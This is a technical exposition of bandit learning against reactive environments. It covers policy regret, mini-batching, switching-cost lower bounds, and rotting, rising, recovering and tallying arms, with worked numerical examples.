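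Let R(J) be the algorithm's bound on external regret over J rounds. Its regret over the T/τ blocks, counted in real rounds, is then at most τR(T/τ). This compares the learner with arm k played for one block after the learner's own earlier blocks, whereas policy regret needs a comparison with arm k played from the start. From round m + 1 of the block onward, the two comparisons give the same reward, because the current action and the m before it are all k. In the first m rounds they can differ by at most 1 per round, which adds up to at most m per block and Tm/τ overall. If τ doesn't divide T exactly, fewer than τ rounds are left over, and they add less than τ. Altogether,

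policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The algorithm's own bound must hold against an adaptive adversary, since the average reward in one block may depend on the arm in the block before. Exp3's bound does. Arora and colleagues use it in the form R(J) = √(7JK ln K), which has a larger constant than the bound given earlier. The first term is then √(7K ln K × Tτ), which grows with the block length, while the second term shrinks. With τ = (7K ln K)^(−1/3) × T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3), and the bound is

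(m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + τ.

For a million rounds, two arms and a memory of one round, this formula gives blocks of about 47 rounds and a bound of about 42,700. The table shows how the bound changes with the block length.

| Block length τ | Learning term, τR(T/τ) | Reaction term, Tm/τ | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,000 | 200,000 | 207,000 |
| 47 | 21,400 | 21,300 | 42,700 |
| 75 | 27,000 | 13,300 | 40,400 |
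| 1,000 | 98,500 | 1,000 | 100,500 |

With the same constant, the bound on Exp3's external regret is about 3,100, or 0.003 per round. The bound on mini-batched Exp3's policy regret per round would take about 2.6 billion rounds to fall to that level.

In return, the learner competes with a benchmark that it could have achieved. Without mini-batching, Exp3 learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against the copying opponent. With mini-batches of 47 rounds, cooperating for a block earns an average of 0.6 per round if the previous block was cooperative and 0.587 if it wasn't, because only the first round suffers from the earlier defection. Defecting for a block earns 0.217 after a cooperative block and 0.2 after a defecting one. Cooperating therefore earns at least 0.38 more per round, whichever action came before. Over a million rounds, Exp3's bound implies that the mini-batched version defects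 in at most about 1,190 of 21,276 blocks on average. Mini-batching also leads Exp3 to choose plain headlines in the news site example.

In 2002, Merhav and co-authors obtained policy regret of order T^(2/3), also by preventing the learner from changing its action often, but their learner received more feedback than a bandit learner does. Arora and colleagues point out that this earlier work offered one specific algorithm and did not explain what was wrong with the standard definition of regret. Mini-batching works with any bandit algorithm that has a suitable regret bound. It converts external regret of order T^q into policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)), so an algorithm with external regret of order T^(3/4) gets policy regret of order T^(4/5).

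The learner doesn't need to know m to use the method, but the bound then grows in proportion to m + 1. A designer who knows m can have the learner leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The averages then don't depend on earlier blocks, so the underlying algorithm needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries. The designer can also use longer blocks when m is larger, which makes the bound grow only with the cube root of m. If m is 100, for example, the standard blocks of 47 rounds are too short for the theorem to apply. With blocks of about 1,600 rounds, the bound is about 189,000 over a million rounds, or 0.19 per round.

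### Why no algorithm can do better in general

Arora and colleagues had no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might still have achieved √T regret. Two later papers ruled that out using switching costs, the simplest case of an environment with memory. The learner loses 1 each time it changes arms, but its actions don't otherwise affect the arms' rewards. The benchmark plays one arm throughout, so it has no switching costs.

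Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, proved the first lower bound of order T^(2/3) for this problem. In their construction, the rewards of two arms follow the same random walk, so both change by the same random amount each round. One arm is always better by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 when T is a million, but the learner doesn't know which one.

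While it stays with an arm, the learner sees only a random walk, which looks the same on either arm. When it switches, its reward changes by a random step plus or minus 0.01. The steps are typically about 1 in size, so detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. Without those switches, the learner can only guess which arm is better, so it picks the worse one half the time and loses about 5,000 on average. For a gap of ε between the arms, these two losses are about 1/ε² and εT/2, and choosing ε = T^(−1/3) makes both of order T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir used this construction to prove that regret is at least T^(2/3)/40, which is 250 here.

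This argument's weakness is that a random walk doesn't stay between 0 and 1. After a million steps, it is typically about 1,000 away from where it started. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir therefore had to let the range of possible rewards drift over time, and left the usual case of rewards in [0,1] open.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, closed the gap with a multi-scale random walk. An ordinary random walk adds a random step to the previous round's value, while a multi-scale walk adds it to the value from a "parent" round, which may be much earlier. Changing the last 1 in t's binary form to a 0 gives the parent of round t. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent is 10110000, or round 176. Round 128 is 10000000, so its parent is round 0.

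The walk's depth is the largest number of random steps that add up to a single value. A small depth keeps the rewards within [0,1]. The walk's width is the largest number of rounds that any one point in time separates from their parents. The width limits how much the learner can find out from one switch. The table gives both for a million rounds.

| How the shared part of the rewards moves | Depth | Width |
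|---|---|---|
| Independent draw in every round | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary random walk | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Multi-scale random walk | at most 20 | at most 20 |

If the draws are independent, the learner can stay with one arm for a long time, average its rewards, switch once and do the same for the other arm. In the multi-scale walk, depth and width are both at most about log₂ T, so the rewards stay in range and the learner still has to switch often. Dekel and colleagues proved that some sequence of rewards gives any learner a regret of at least

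K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T).

The result also holds if every reward is 0 or 1, as with clicks. For two arms and a million rounds, though, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 6, while mini-batching's upper bound is 42,700. The theorem establishes how regret grows in the long run, but it gives little information about how large regret must be after a million rounds.

It also implies a trade-off between regret and switches. If an algorithm has regret of order T^α before switching costs, some sequence of rewards makes it switch about T^(2(1−α)) times, up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 has α = 1/2, so some sequence of rewards makes it switch in a large share of all rounds. An algorithm that switches only about T^(2/3) times must have regret of at least order T^(2/3).

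Since switching costs need a memory of only one round, the lower bound applies to bounded memory in general, and mini-batching has the best possible exponent. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the remaining logarithmic factor for switching costs. The best achievable regret is of order

K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or of order T if that is smaller. Playing one arm throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. The multi-scale walk links rounds that are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on apart, so a switch gives some information at each of these distances. Gan's algorithm switches between two arms at a random time within a block. It compares average rewards over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the switch, which gives the most weight to the rounds next to it. It also makes short detours to other arms, more often after a large loss, and these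 offset an error that comes from keeping the same arm for many rounds. It makes at most four switches inside each block.

This improves the theory more than the practice. The constant in Gan's proof is 310, so the regret bound for two arms and a million rounds is about 700,000. It falls below mini-batching's bound only after more than 10^380 rounds. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, so the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

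### Why seeing every reward helps with switching costs

With full information, the learner sees the rewards of all the arms after every round. The best regret rate is then √(T ln K), with or without switching costs. In the random-walk example, a full-information learner sees in round 1 that one arm's reward is 0.01 higher, so it never has to switch again. A bandit learner can compare two arms only by switching between them, and it incurs a switching cost each time.

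Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) show in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* exactly when partial feedback is enough to avoid this higher regret. They describe feedback by listing, for each arm, the arms whose rewards the learner sees when playing it. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order √T if every pair of arms contains one that reveals the rewards of both, and at least of order T^(2/3) otherwise.

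Three arms in a ring meet the condition if each reveals its own reward and that of the next arm. No arm reveals all three rewards, but the learner can compare any two arms while playing one of them. The condition fails if two arms reveal only their own rewards and the third reveals all three. To compare the first two, the learner would have to play the third arm, which might give low rewards.

The smallest example has two arms, one revealing both rewards and the other revealing nothing. A learner on the second arm has to visit the first to compare them, like a bandit learner, but during a visit it can see which arm is earning more. This allows regret of order √T, instead of the T^(2/3) that the need for visits suggests. The algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues starts a visit with a small probability κ in each round, and stays on the revealing arm for as long as that arm has earned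 more since the visit began. Each visit therefore adds at most one unit of lost reward and two switches, and all visits together add at most about 3κT to the regret. If the revealing arm is the better one over the whole game, the learner misses about 1/κ chances on average to start a visit that would last to the end. Setting κ = 1/√T, or one in a thousand for a million rounds, gives the √T rate. A bandit learner can't use this rule, because during a visit it doesn't see the other arm's reward.

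Full information stops helping once the environment's memory affects more than the cost of switching. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir proved a T^(2/3) lower bound for full information with a memory of two rounds. Their environment takes the bandit problem with switching costs and delays each reward and switching cost by one round. Both arms then give the same reward in each round, which depends on the learner's previous two actions. The learner gains no extra information from seeing both rewards, because it still can't see what it would have received after different earlier actions.

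That left open the case of a one-round memory. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) settled it by delaying the ordinary reward by one round but applying the switching cost immediately. The current action then affects the current reward only through the switching cost, which the learner already knows. The T^(2/3) lower bound therefore also holds for a one-round memory, even with full information. The next table gives the best possible rates, omitting logarithmic factors and the number of arms.

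| Environment | Learner sees its own reward | Learner sees every arm's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | T^(2/3) | √T |
| Any fixed memory of one round or more | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir also report an earlier result for a learner with still more feedback, which learns after each round the reward it would have received after every possible history of its own actions. Its policy regret against an environment with bounded memory is of order √T. The slower rate in the table therefore comes from not knowing how the environment would have reacted to other actions.

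### Faster rates when the environment keeps to one rule

The lower bounds depend on rewards that drift. Both arms' rewards move together, so the learner can't compare one arm's reward last week with the other's today. If the rewards don't drift, the learner can make such comparisons and needs few switches. When each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that a bandit learner can have regret close to √T even with switching costs, using only about ln ln T switches (ln ln T is less than 3 for a million rounds).

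An algorithm can guarantee low policy regret even when the environment reacts to the learner, provided the environment always reacts in the same way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* gives a policy regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against an opponent that follows a fixed rule and remembers the last m episodes. The bound requires that a small change in the learner's policy produce only a small change in the opponent's response, and that the learner be able to infer enough about the hidden state from what it observes.

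Like mini-batching, this algorithm stays with one policy for a long time. It keeps a set of models of the game and the opponent that fit the data so far, and uses the policy that looks best under the most favorable of them. Each stretch may last up to twice as long as the one before, but the learner ends it early if the data contradict the model. In the bound, the opponent's memory adds a term proportional to m ln T, where T now counts episodes. With mini-batching, memory adds Tm/τ, because the learner incurs regret while the opponent adjusts at the start of every block. The √T rate is the best possible here, because a matching lower bound holds even when the opponent has no memory.

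Tit-for-tat and the news site both follow fixed rules, so a learner that knew this could do much better than the T^(2/3) bound. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for a while, then defect for a while, and keep whichever earned more. This plan could mislead the learner if the rewards also changed for outside reasons, such as a news cycle that made readers more interested during one trial. Mini-batching keeps its guarantee in that case.

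Other recent work keeps the drifting rewards but changes the algorithm or the restriction on the adversary. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) starts from metrical task systems, problems in which the penalty for moving between states grows with the distance between them. Its algorithm for m-memory-bounded adversaries keeps its current arm while its arm probabilities stay the same and draws again only when they change, rather than using fixed blocks.

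*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits the size of the environment's reaction instead of the length of its memory. Losses may depend on the learner's entire history, but the total effect of that history must be at most of order √T. This limit allows a small permanent effect that mini-batching doesn't cover, such as a single early action that lowers every later reward by 1/√T. The limit can rule out large effects that last only a few rounds, including switching costs. At the news site, a policy of sensational headlines lowers the reward by 0.5 in nearly every round, so the total effect is about 0.5T, far above the limit.

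### What bounded memory leaves out

Bounded memory is a strong form of recovery from mistakes, since every action stops affecting rewards after m rounds. Many realistic reactions don't fit this assumption. A reader who cancels a subscription after one bad headline doesn't return even if the next hundred are good, and a machine's wear depends on its total use. The earlier opponents that run Exp3 or punish a single defection forever don't fit either.

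An environment that forgets gradually is easier to handle. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends its guarantee to opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically, so that each episode counts for a fixed fraction less than the one after it.

A finite memory also has to be short compared with the length of the game. With two arms and the best block length for a known m, the mini-batching bound exceeds T once m is more than about 1.5% of T, so a site that runs for 1,000 days could get no guarantee if its readers' reactions lasted longer than about two weeks.

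The learner also cannot check the bounded-memory assumption from its own experience. Suppose a wrong first move makes every later reward 0. A learner that makes this move sees the same rewards as it would if every arm gave 0 from round 2 on, whatever it did. Its policy regret is T − 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A designer who relies on bounded memory therefore needs other evidence for it, such as knowledge of how the environment works or data from many separate runs.

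### When the best fixed arm is a poor benchmark

Policy regret against a fixed arm can be low even if the learner earns far less than it could. Suppose two jokes get stale when repeated. Each earns 1 if the previous joke was the other one, and 0.2 if it was the same. This environment has a memory of one round. Always telling the same joke earns 0.2 per round, while alternating earns 1.

Mini-batched Exp3 easily meets its guarantee here because its benchmark is only 0.2. It tells one joke 47 times in a row before choosing again, so only the first round of a block can earn 1, and it averages about 0.21. Ordinary Exp3 has a weaker guarantee but averages about 0.6, nearly three times as much. Whenever it starts to favor one joke, that joke is stale more often, and the estimates lower its probability again. Exp3 therefore chooses each joke about half the time and repeats itself in only about half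 the rounds.

The blocks cause this loss. They help when an action's value appears only after the learner has repeated it, as with cooperation, but hurt when the value comes from switching between actions. Mini-batching measures what each arm earns when the learner keeps playing it, so the learner can't discover that alternating is better.

A stronger benchmark allows some switching. Arora and colleagues extend mini-batching to compete with the best sequence that changes arms at most s times. Each change spoils the comparison in at most one block, so the extra regret from these blocks is at most sτ. Using Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 for changing benchmarks, they obtain a policy regret of at most

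(m + 1)(7Ks ln(KT))^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

plus a smaller term of order T^(1/3) when s is fixed. With two arms, a memory of one round and a million rounds, this bound exceeds T once s is more than about 600. The alternating sequence makes 999,999 changes.

To compete with the best sequence of actions, a learner must learn how rewards depend on combinations of its last m actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. Stricter assumptions about how rewards depend on past actions can reduce that number. In tallying bandits, for example, an arm's reward depends only on how often the learner has played it in the last m rounds.

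## What if an arm's reward changes with how it is played?

A learner can often compete with the best sequence of actions, not just the best fixed arm, if each arm's reward follows a rule that depends only on that arm's own plays. This rule, called a reward process, might give the arm's average reward as a function of how many times the learner has played it or how long ago the last play was. Unlike bounded memory, a reward process allows a play to affect the arm's rewards for the rest of the game, as when a machine wears out with use. But the designer has to know the general shape of the rule.

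### Rested arms, restless arms and Gittins's index

A rested arm changes only when the learner plays it, while a restless arm changes with time whether or not the learner plays it. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. Someone who divides computing time among several optimization programs faces rested arms, because a program makes progress only while it runs. A coach who picks one athlete for each competition faces restless arms, because all the athletes keep training whether or not they are picked.

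If the designer already knows how every arm will change, there is nothing to learn, and choosing arms is purely a planning problem. John Gittins solved it for rested arms in the 1970s. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, trace the question to a 1972 paper by Jones and Gittins. In the standard version, each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor β below 1. Gittins's index of an arm is

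max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds until stopping),

where a stopping rule says when to leave the arm. Playing the arm with the highest index in every round is optimal. Each index depends on one arm only, so the designer never has to work through all the combinations of the arms' states.

Suppose β is 0.9 and an arm pays 0 on its first play and 1 on every later play. Its index is 0.9, so the learner should prefer it to an arm that always pays 0.8, even though its first play pays nothing. If an arm's rewards only fall, playing it longer lowers the ratio, so its index is its next reward. If they only rise, the best stopping rule is never to stop, and the index depends on the arm's whole future, which makes rising rewards much harder to learn about than falling ones.

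Gittins's theorem assumes that an arm stays the same while the learner plays others. It fails for restless arms, because waiting to play one changes its reward.

### Rotting arms

A rotting arm is a rested arm whose average reward never rises from one play to the next. Levine and colleagues have in mind advertisements that lose their effect on a user who keeps seeing them, and workers who get bored with repeated tasks.

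When the rewards are known, the best plan is the greedy one, which always plays the arm whose next reward is highest. Levine and colleagues prove this by changing any other plan into the greedy one step by step. At each step, they find the first round in which the plan doesn't choose the highest available reward, insert that reward there, delay the remaining plays by one round and drop the last one. The inserted reward is at least as large as the dropped one, so the total doesn't fall.

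In one test problem, the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 for its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 afterwards. Over 30,000 rounds, the greedy plan, which plays the second arm 7,500 times and then switches to the first, earns 18,750. The best fixed arm, the second, earns 16,500. Regret in this literature is complete policy regret, so it is measured against the greedy plan's 18,750.

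To learn such a plan, Levine and colleagues average only the latest M rewards of each arm and play the arm with the highest average. Noise of about 1/√M in each average adds about T/√M to the regret over the game. A larger M reduces this noise but slows the response to change, because an arm whose reward has just collapsed can keep a good average for up to M more plays, or KM over all arms. The two losses balance when M is about (T/K)^(2/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of T is the same as for bounded memory in general, but here it comes from the fixed window and not from the problem itself.

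In *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed window. Their algorithm, FEWA, starts every round with all the arms and compares their latest single rewards, then the averages of their latest two, then three, and so on. At each window length h, it discards any arm whose average is more than 2c(h) below the best, where c(h) is a margin for noise that shrinks as 1/√h. It stops when the window covers every play of one of the remaining arms, and plays that arm. FEWA detects large drops quickly because they show up in short windows, while a small drop takes a longer window to detect but reduces reward little in the meantime.

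For rewards in [0,1], FEWA's regret is at most

6.5 (√(KT) + K) √(ln T) + 2K.

With two arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 34,200. For the same numbers and a memory of one round, mini-batched Exp3's bound is 42,700, and it applies to regret against a fixed arm, which is a weaker benchmark.

The rate stays near √(KT) because each mistake adds about as much regret as it does in an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose FEWA has played some arm h more times than the greedy plan would have. The arm passed the test for windows of about that length, so its average over the extra plays was within about 4c(h) of the best reward still available. The extra plays therefore add at most about 4h × c(h) to the regret, which is of order √h. There are at most T extra plays across all K arms, so the bound on total regret is largest when each arm has T/K of them, which gives a rate of K × √(T/K) = √(KT).

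This argument depends on rewards never rising. Apart from noise, the average of an arm's past rewards can't be lower than its next reward, so old data may make an arm look too good but never too bad. FEWA therefore doesn't need to keep rechecking an arm that it has stopped playing. It can't beat √(KT) regret in general, since an ordinary stochastic bandit is a rotting bandit whose average rewards stay constant. Seznec and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor √(ln T) is necessary. Without noise, playing the arm whose latest reward was highest has regret of at most K − 1, however long the game lasts.

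Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) simplified the method in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*. For each arm, RAW-UCB computes one UCB score from the latest reward, another from the latest two, and so on, then uses the lowest. When rewards only fall, each score is a valid upper bound on the arm's next reward, so the lowest is the tightest bound.

RAW-UCB correctly handles the arm whose reward is 0.8 for 100 plays and 0.2 afterwards. After 200 plays, ordinary UCB still chooses that arm over one with a steady reward of 0.6. With the same bonus formula, the arm's latest 100 plays give it a score of only 0.52, so RAW-UCB chooses the better arm. The algorithm also works for restless rotting arms, without needing the type of arm as an input. For restless arms with a variation budget V, its regret is of order (VKT²)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly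 the best possible.

The regret guarantee improves further when the learner knows more about the decay. Levine and colleagues consider arms whose reward is an unknown constant plus a decaying part that follows one of a known, finite list of curves. Their algorithm finds the curve that best fits each arm's rewards, subtracts it, and applies a version of UCB to the constants. With high probability, regret grows only as ln T if the curves can be told apart after enough plays.

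In all 100 noisy runs of their two-arm problem, the sliding-window method had lower regret than UCB and two UCB variants that forget old data. Seznec and colleagues then compared the sliding-window method with FEWA on a two-arm problem with one drop in reward, using 10,000 rounds and 500 runs for each size of drop. FEWA was almost always better, and the best window for the sliding-window method depended on the size of the drop. However, they ran FEWA with much narrower noise margins than its theorem requires.

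A second test had ten arms, nine of which dropped in reward after 1,000 plays. The UCB variants for restless arms did badly because they kept returning to poor arms that hadn't changed. FEWA took 2,271 seconds per run, and a faster version took 7 seconds but had 22% more regret.

### Rising arms

A rising arm is a rested arm whose reward never falls from one play to the next, like a program that improves with training. Heidari, Kearns and Roth proved in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (2016) that when every arm is rising, the best plan is to play a single arm throughout, because dividing the rounds between two arms would mean playing the low early part of both. The best fixed arm is therefore also the best sequence, so policy regret equals complete policy regret.

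Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives min(1, n/400) on its n-th play, without noise. Over 1,000 rounds, playing only A earns 500 and playing only B earns 800.5. But B gives less than A for its first 199 plays, and its running total catches up with A's only after 399. A learner that picks the arm with the higher latest reward tries B once, gets 0.0025, and plays A from then on. Its policy regret is about 301, but its external regret is below 1 because, given the learner's earlier plays, B would have given at most 0.005 in any round. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) makes the same point about Exp3, whose √T bound covers only external regret.

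Giving B more time might not help, because its reward could stop rising. In a second problem, B follows the same curve up to its 120th play and then stays at 0.3. Playing B alone then earns only 282, so A is the better arm. The table gives the policy regret of four plans in both problems.

| Plan | B rises to 1 | B stops at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Play A throughout | 300.5 | 0 |
| Play B 100 times, then A | 337.9 | 37.4 |
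| Play B 121 times, then choose | 0 | 42.1 |
| Play B throughout | 0 | 217.9 |

B's first 120 rewards are identical in the two problems, so no analysis of them can tell the problems apart. A learner that stops playing B earlier has large regret in the first problem, and one that continues playing it has some regret in the second. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds and B's reward takes 4,000 plays to reach 1, these regrets are all about ten times as large, so they remain about the same share of T.

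Fiandri and colleagues use twins like these to prove that no algorithm has sublinear regret on every problem with rising arms. Every learner has a regret of at least about γT/12 on some problem with two arms and noise-free rewards that rise by at most γ from one play to the next.

The usual extra assumption is concavity, which means that the gain in reward from one play to the next never grows, as with a skill that improves quickly at first and more slowly later. Metelli and colleagues proved that learning is impossible without such an assumption. Fiandri and colleagues showed that concavity alone isn't enough, by proving a lower bound of T/64 on regret. The example shows why, since both versions of B are concave. If two versions of an arm can be identical for at most T^β plays, with β below 1, the lower bound for noise-free rewards falls to T^β/32, which no longer rules out sublinear regret.

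What concavity provides is an upper limit on an arm's future. After n plays, the arm's reward on a later play t can't exceed

(latest reward) + (t − n) × (latest increment).

Metelli and colleagues use this limit as the score in their algorithm, R-ed-UCB, with t as the current round. In the example, the algorithm first plays each arm twice. B's score is then t/400, so the algorithm plays A until round 200 and then switches to B. If B rises to 1, the algorithm stays with B, and its regret is about 99. If B stops at 0.3, its reward does not increase on its 121st play, and a concave arm that has stopped rising never rises again. The algorithm then returns to A, and its regret is 42.

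Its regret bound depends on how quickly the increments shrink. The next table gives the rates from Fiandri and colleagues. It omits the number of arms from every rate and logarithmic factors from the rates that are powers of T.

| Size of the n-th increment | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks exponentially | ln T | T^(2/3) |
| At most n^(−c), with c above 3/2 | T^(1/c) | T^(2/3) |
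| At most n^(−c), with c above 1 and up to 3/2 | T^(1/c) | T^(1/c) |
| At most n^(−c), with c up to 1 | T | T |

Noise adds the T^(2/3) term because the learner has to estimate an arm's increment and project it far ahead. It estimates the increment by comparing the arm's latest h rewards with the h before them. The error in this estimate is of order h^(−3/2), but the projection multiplies it by up to t, so the projected reward is informative only once h is about t^(2/3). Fiandri and colleagues also prove a T^(2/3) lower bound for noisy rising arms, so no algorithm can avoid this term in general.

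An earlier algorithm by Heidari, Kearns and Roth for concave arms without noise has average regret that goes to zero for any fixed set of curves. This is consistent with the linear lower bound, because a fixed curve levels off early in the game once T is large enough. But Malik, Li and Singh (2022) point out in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

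In simulations, R-ed-UCB did best when a good arm's value became clear only after many plays. Fiandri and colleagues designed a two-arm problem of this kind and averaged the results of 100 runs. For about 20,000 rounds, R-ed-UCB did no better than methods for restless or stationary arms, but it had the lowest regret in the long run. On a problem with 15 arms, it came second to a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses arms using random draws from a probability distribution over each arm's expected reward.

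They also used R-ed-UCB to choose among seven learning programs that classified film reviews, two based on logistic regression and five on neural networks. Each program learned only from the reviews it received. Averaged over 30 runs, R-ed-UCB had the lowest regret, even though the programs' individual learning curves weren't guaranteed to be rising or concave.

### Arms that recover while the learner plays others

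Boredom often fades with time, and a recovering arm can model this because its reward depends on how many rounds have passed since the learner last played it. In a recharging bandit, the reward grows with this waiting time, usually by less and less. A blocking arm is an extreme case that the learner can't play for a fixed number of rounds after each play. Malik and colleagues note that these arms are neither clearly rested nor clearly restless, since time changes them but each play restarts the waiting time.

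Planning is harder here because the learner can earn more by waiting to play an arm than by taking the highest current reward. Suppose arm A always gives 0.5, while arm B gives 0 if the learner played it in the previous round, 0.6 after one round's rest and 1 after two or more. A greedy learner alternates between the arms and averages 0.55 per round. Playing A twice between plays of B averages 0.67, because B then gives 1 each time.

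With only one recovering arm, the designer only has to find the best waiting time. With several, the best waiting times can conflict. Suppose three arms should ideally be played every second, every third and every sixth round. Their shares of the rounds, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, add up to 1, but no schedule works. If the first arm takes all the odd rounds, every other turn of the second arm also falls on an odd round. Deciding whether such a set of intervals fits together is called pinwheel scheduling, and computer scientists know no efficient method that always solves it. Listing all the states doesn't help much either, because ten arms that each take ten rounds to recover fully have about 46 million combinations of waiting times.

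*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) studies health messages that lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a pause. Each message is an arm with a hidden state, which changes by a known rule depending on whether the learner plays the arm. The learner doesn't know the starting states or how effective each message is. The paper's algorithm, ROGUE-TS, is a form of Thompson sampling. In each round, it samples values for these unknowns from its current posterior distribution and plays the arm that would give the highest reward if those values were correct. It then updates the posterior for that arm and uses the known rule to update the estimated states of all arms. Its regret over T rounds, averaged over the prior distribution, is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

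The proof compares ROGUE-TS with the arm that has the highest reward in the current round, given the states that ROGUE-TS's earlier choices produced. This benchmark is weaker than the best plan. By this standard, the greedy learner with the 0.6 reward has no regret, although it gets 0.55 per round and could get 0.67. The bound therefore shows that the learner learns how the messages work, but not that it spaces them well.

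Li and colleagues compared ROGUE-TS with three other algorithms on artificial data, using 20,000 rounds and 20 runs. ROGUE-TS had the lowest regret, and Thompson sampling that ignored habituation and recovery had the highest. They also fitted their model to data from a workplace trial in which office workers received no message, a prompt to stand or a prompt to move every half hour. They then used the fitted model to simulate 1,000 decisions in each of 20 runs. They report that ROGUE-TS gained nearly one minute of standing time per half hour over the next best algorithm. But they write that its regret had only approached that of ROGUE-UCB, an earlier algorithm for the same model, by the end, so it is unclear which of the two did better. Both tests used data generated from the model that ROGUE-TS assumes, which gives it an advantage.

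A trial also has to show whether a message works, and a learner that quickly abandons a message leaves too little data to tell. Li and colleagues therefore give every arm a minimum probability of being chosen. The required minimum falls in proportion to 1/T as the trial gets longer, so the extra regret in their bound stays constant. With 15 simulated participants and 90 decisions each, this change raised the chance of detecting a real effect to above 90%, which the unmodified algorithms didn't reach.

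### Counting recent plays

Arms can also recover in a tallying bandit, where an arm's expected reward depends only on how many times it was played in the last m rounds. Old plays eventually drop out of the count. The reward may rise, fall or do both as the count increases. Malik and colleagues include the current round in the m rounds, so m = 1 gives an ordinary stochastic bandit. The two jokes that go stale when repeated form a tallying bandit with m = 2.

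Malik and colleagues show what can go wrong without such a structure by describing an environment with two actions that gives a reward only when the learner's last m − 1 actions match a secret code. The rule never changes, but finding the code takes about 2^m rounds, or about a million when m is 20. In a tallying bandit, by contrast, each arm has only m possible average rewards, so the learner has mK numbers to estimate.

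Without noise, the learner can play each arm m times in a row, observe all these numbers and then plan the rest of the game. Its regret is at most (m + 1)K. With noise, the same approach gives regret of order T^(2/3). Malik and colleagues improve on this by combining testing and planning. Their algorithm considers every plan that repeats a sequence of √T actions, because at least one such plan is always nearly optimal. It uses estimates of the mK numbers to calculate the value of every plan, so it doesn't have to test each one separately. To estimate the number for a given arm and count, it runs the remaining plan that produces that combination most often, after an initial stretch that clears the effects of earlier plays. It then discards the plans that are clearly worse than the best and repeats the process with more data.

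The algorithm's complete policy regret is of order mK√T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order √(mKT), because the learner may have to find the best of about mK unknown rewards. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(mK). If m is proportional to T, the lower bound is linear in T, so a tallying bandit whose memory lasts the whole game is unlearnable. Rotting bandits also have such a memory, and they are learnable only because their rewards never rise.

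The algorithm is far from practical. With two arms and m = 2, the constants in the theorem are so large that the bound falls below T only after about six billion rounds. The list of plans is also enormous, with 2^100 entries for two arms and 10,000 rounds. The designer must also know m, although Malik and colleagues suggest that an upper limit on m would be enough to keep the √T rate, though with a worse dependence on that limit and on K.

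### When the assumed form is wrong

A guarantee for one reward process can fail completely on another. In the rising example, RAW-UCB without noise follows the latest rewards, so it stops playing B after one play and has a regret of about 301. The rule that old data never make an arm look too bad is false when rewards rise or when an arm recovers. A rotting method may stop playing a recovering arm and never detect that it has become good again.

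R-ed-UCB is vulnerable to a much smaller error. Suppose B's reward pauses at 0.3 for a single play and then continues to rise to 1, so its curve is no longer concave. R-ed-UCB measures one increment of zero, gives B a score of 0.3 and never plays it again, which leads to a regret of about 342. The algorithm can't correct this mistake because it would need more data from B, not A.

Mixing two learnable types of arm can make a problem unlearnable. Seznec and colleagues prove in the RAW-UCB paper that if one rotting arm is rested and the other restless, any learner has a regret of at least about T/8 on some problem. For example, suppose a breaking news story gives a reward of 0.5 per play for the first 500 rounds and 0 afterwards, while a general article gives 1 for at least its first 500 plays. If readers then tire of the article and its reward falls to 0, the best plan is to run the news story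 for the first 500 rounds and the article for the next 500, which earns 750. Running the article first earns only 500. If readers never tire of the article, running it for all 1,000 rounds earns 1,000, while running the news story first earns 750. The learner can't tell which case it is in until the news story is worthless. Dividing the first 500 rounds equally between the two and then running the article limits its regret to 125, or T/8, in either case.

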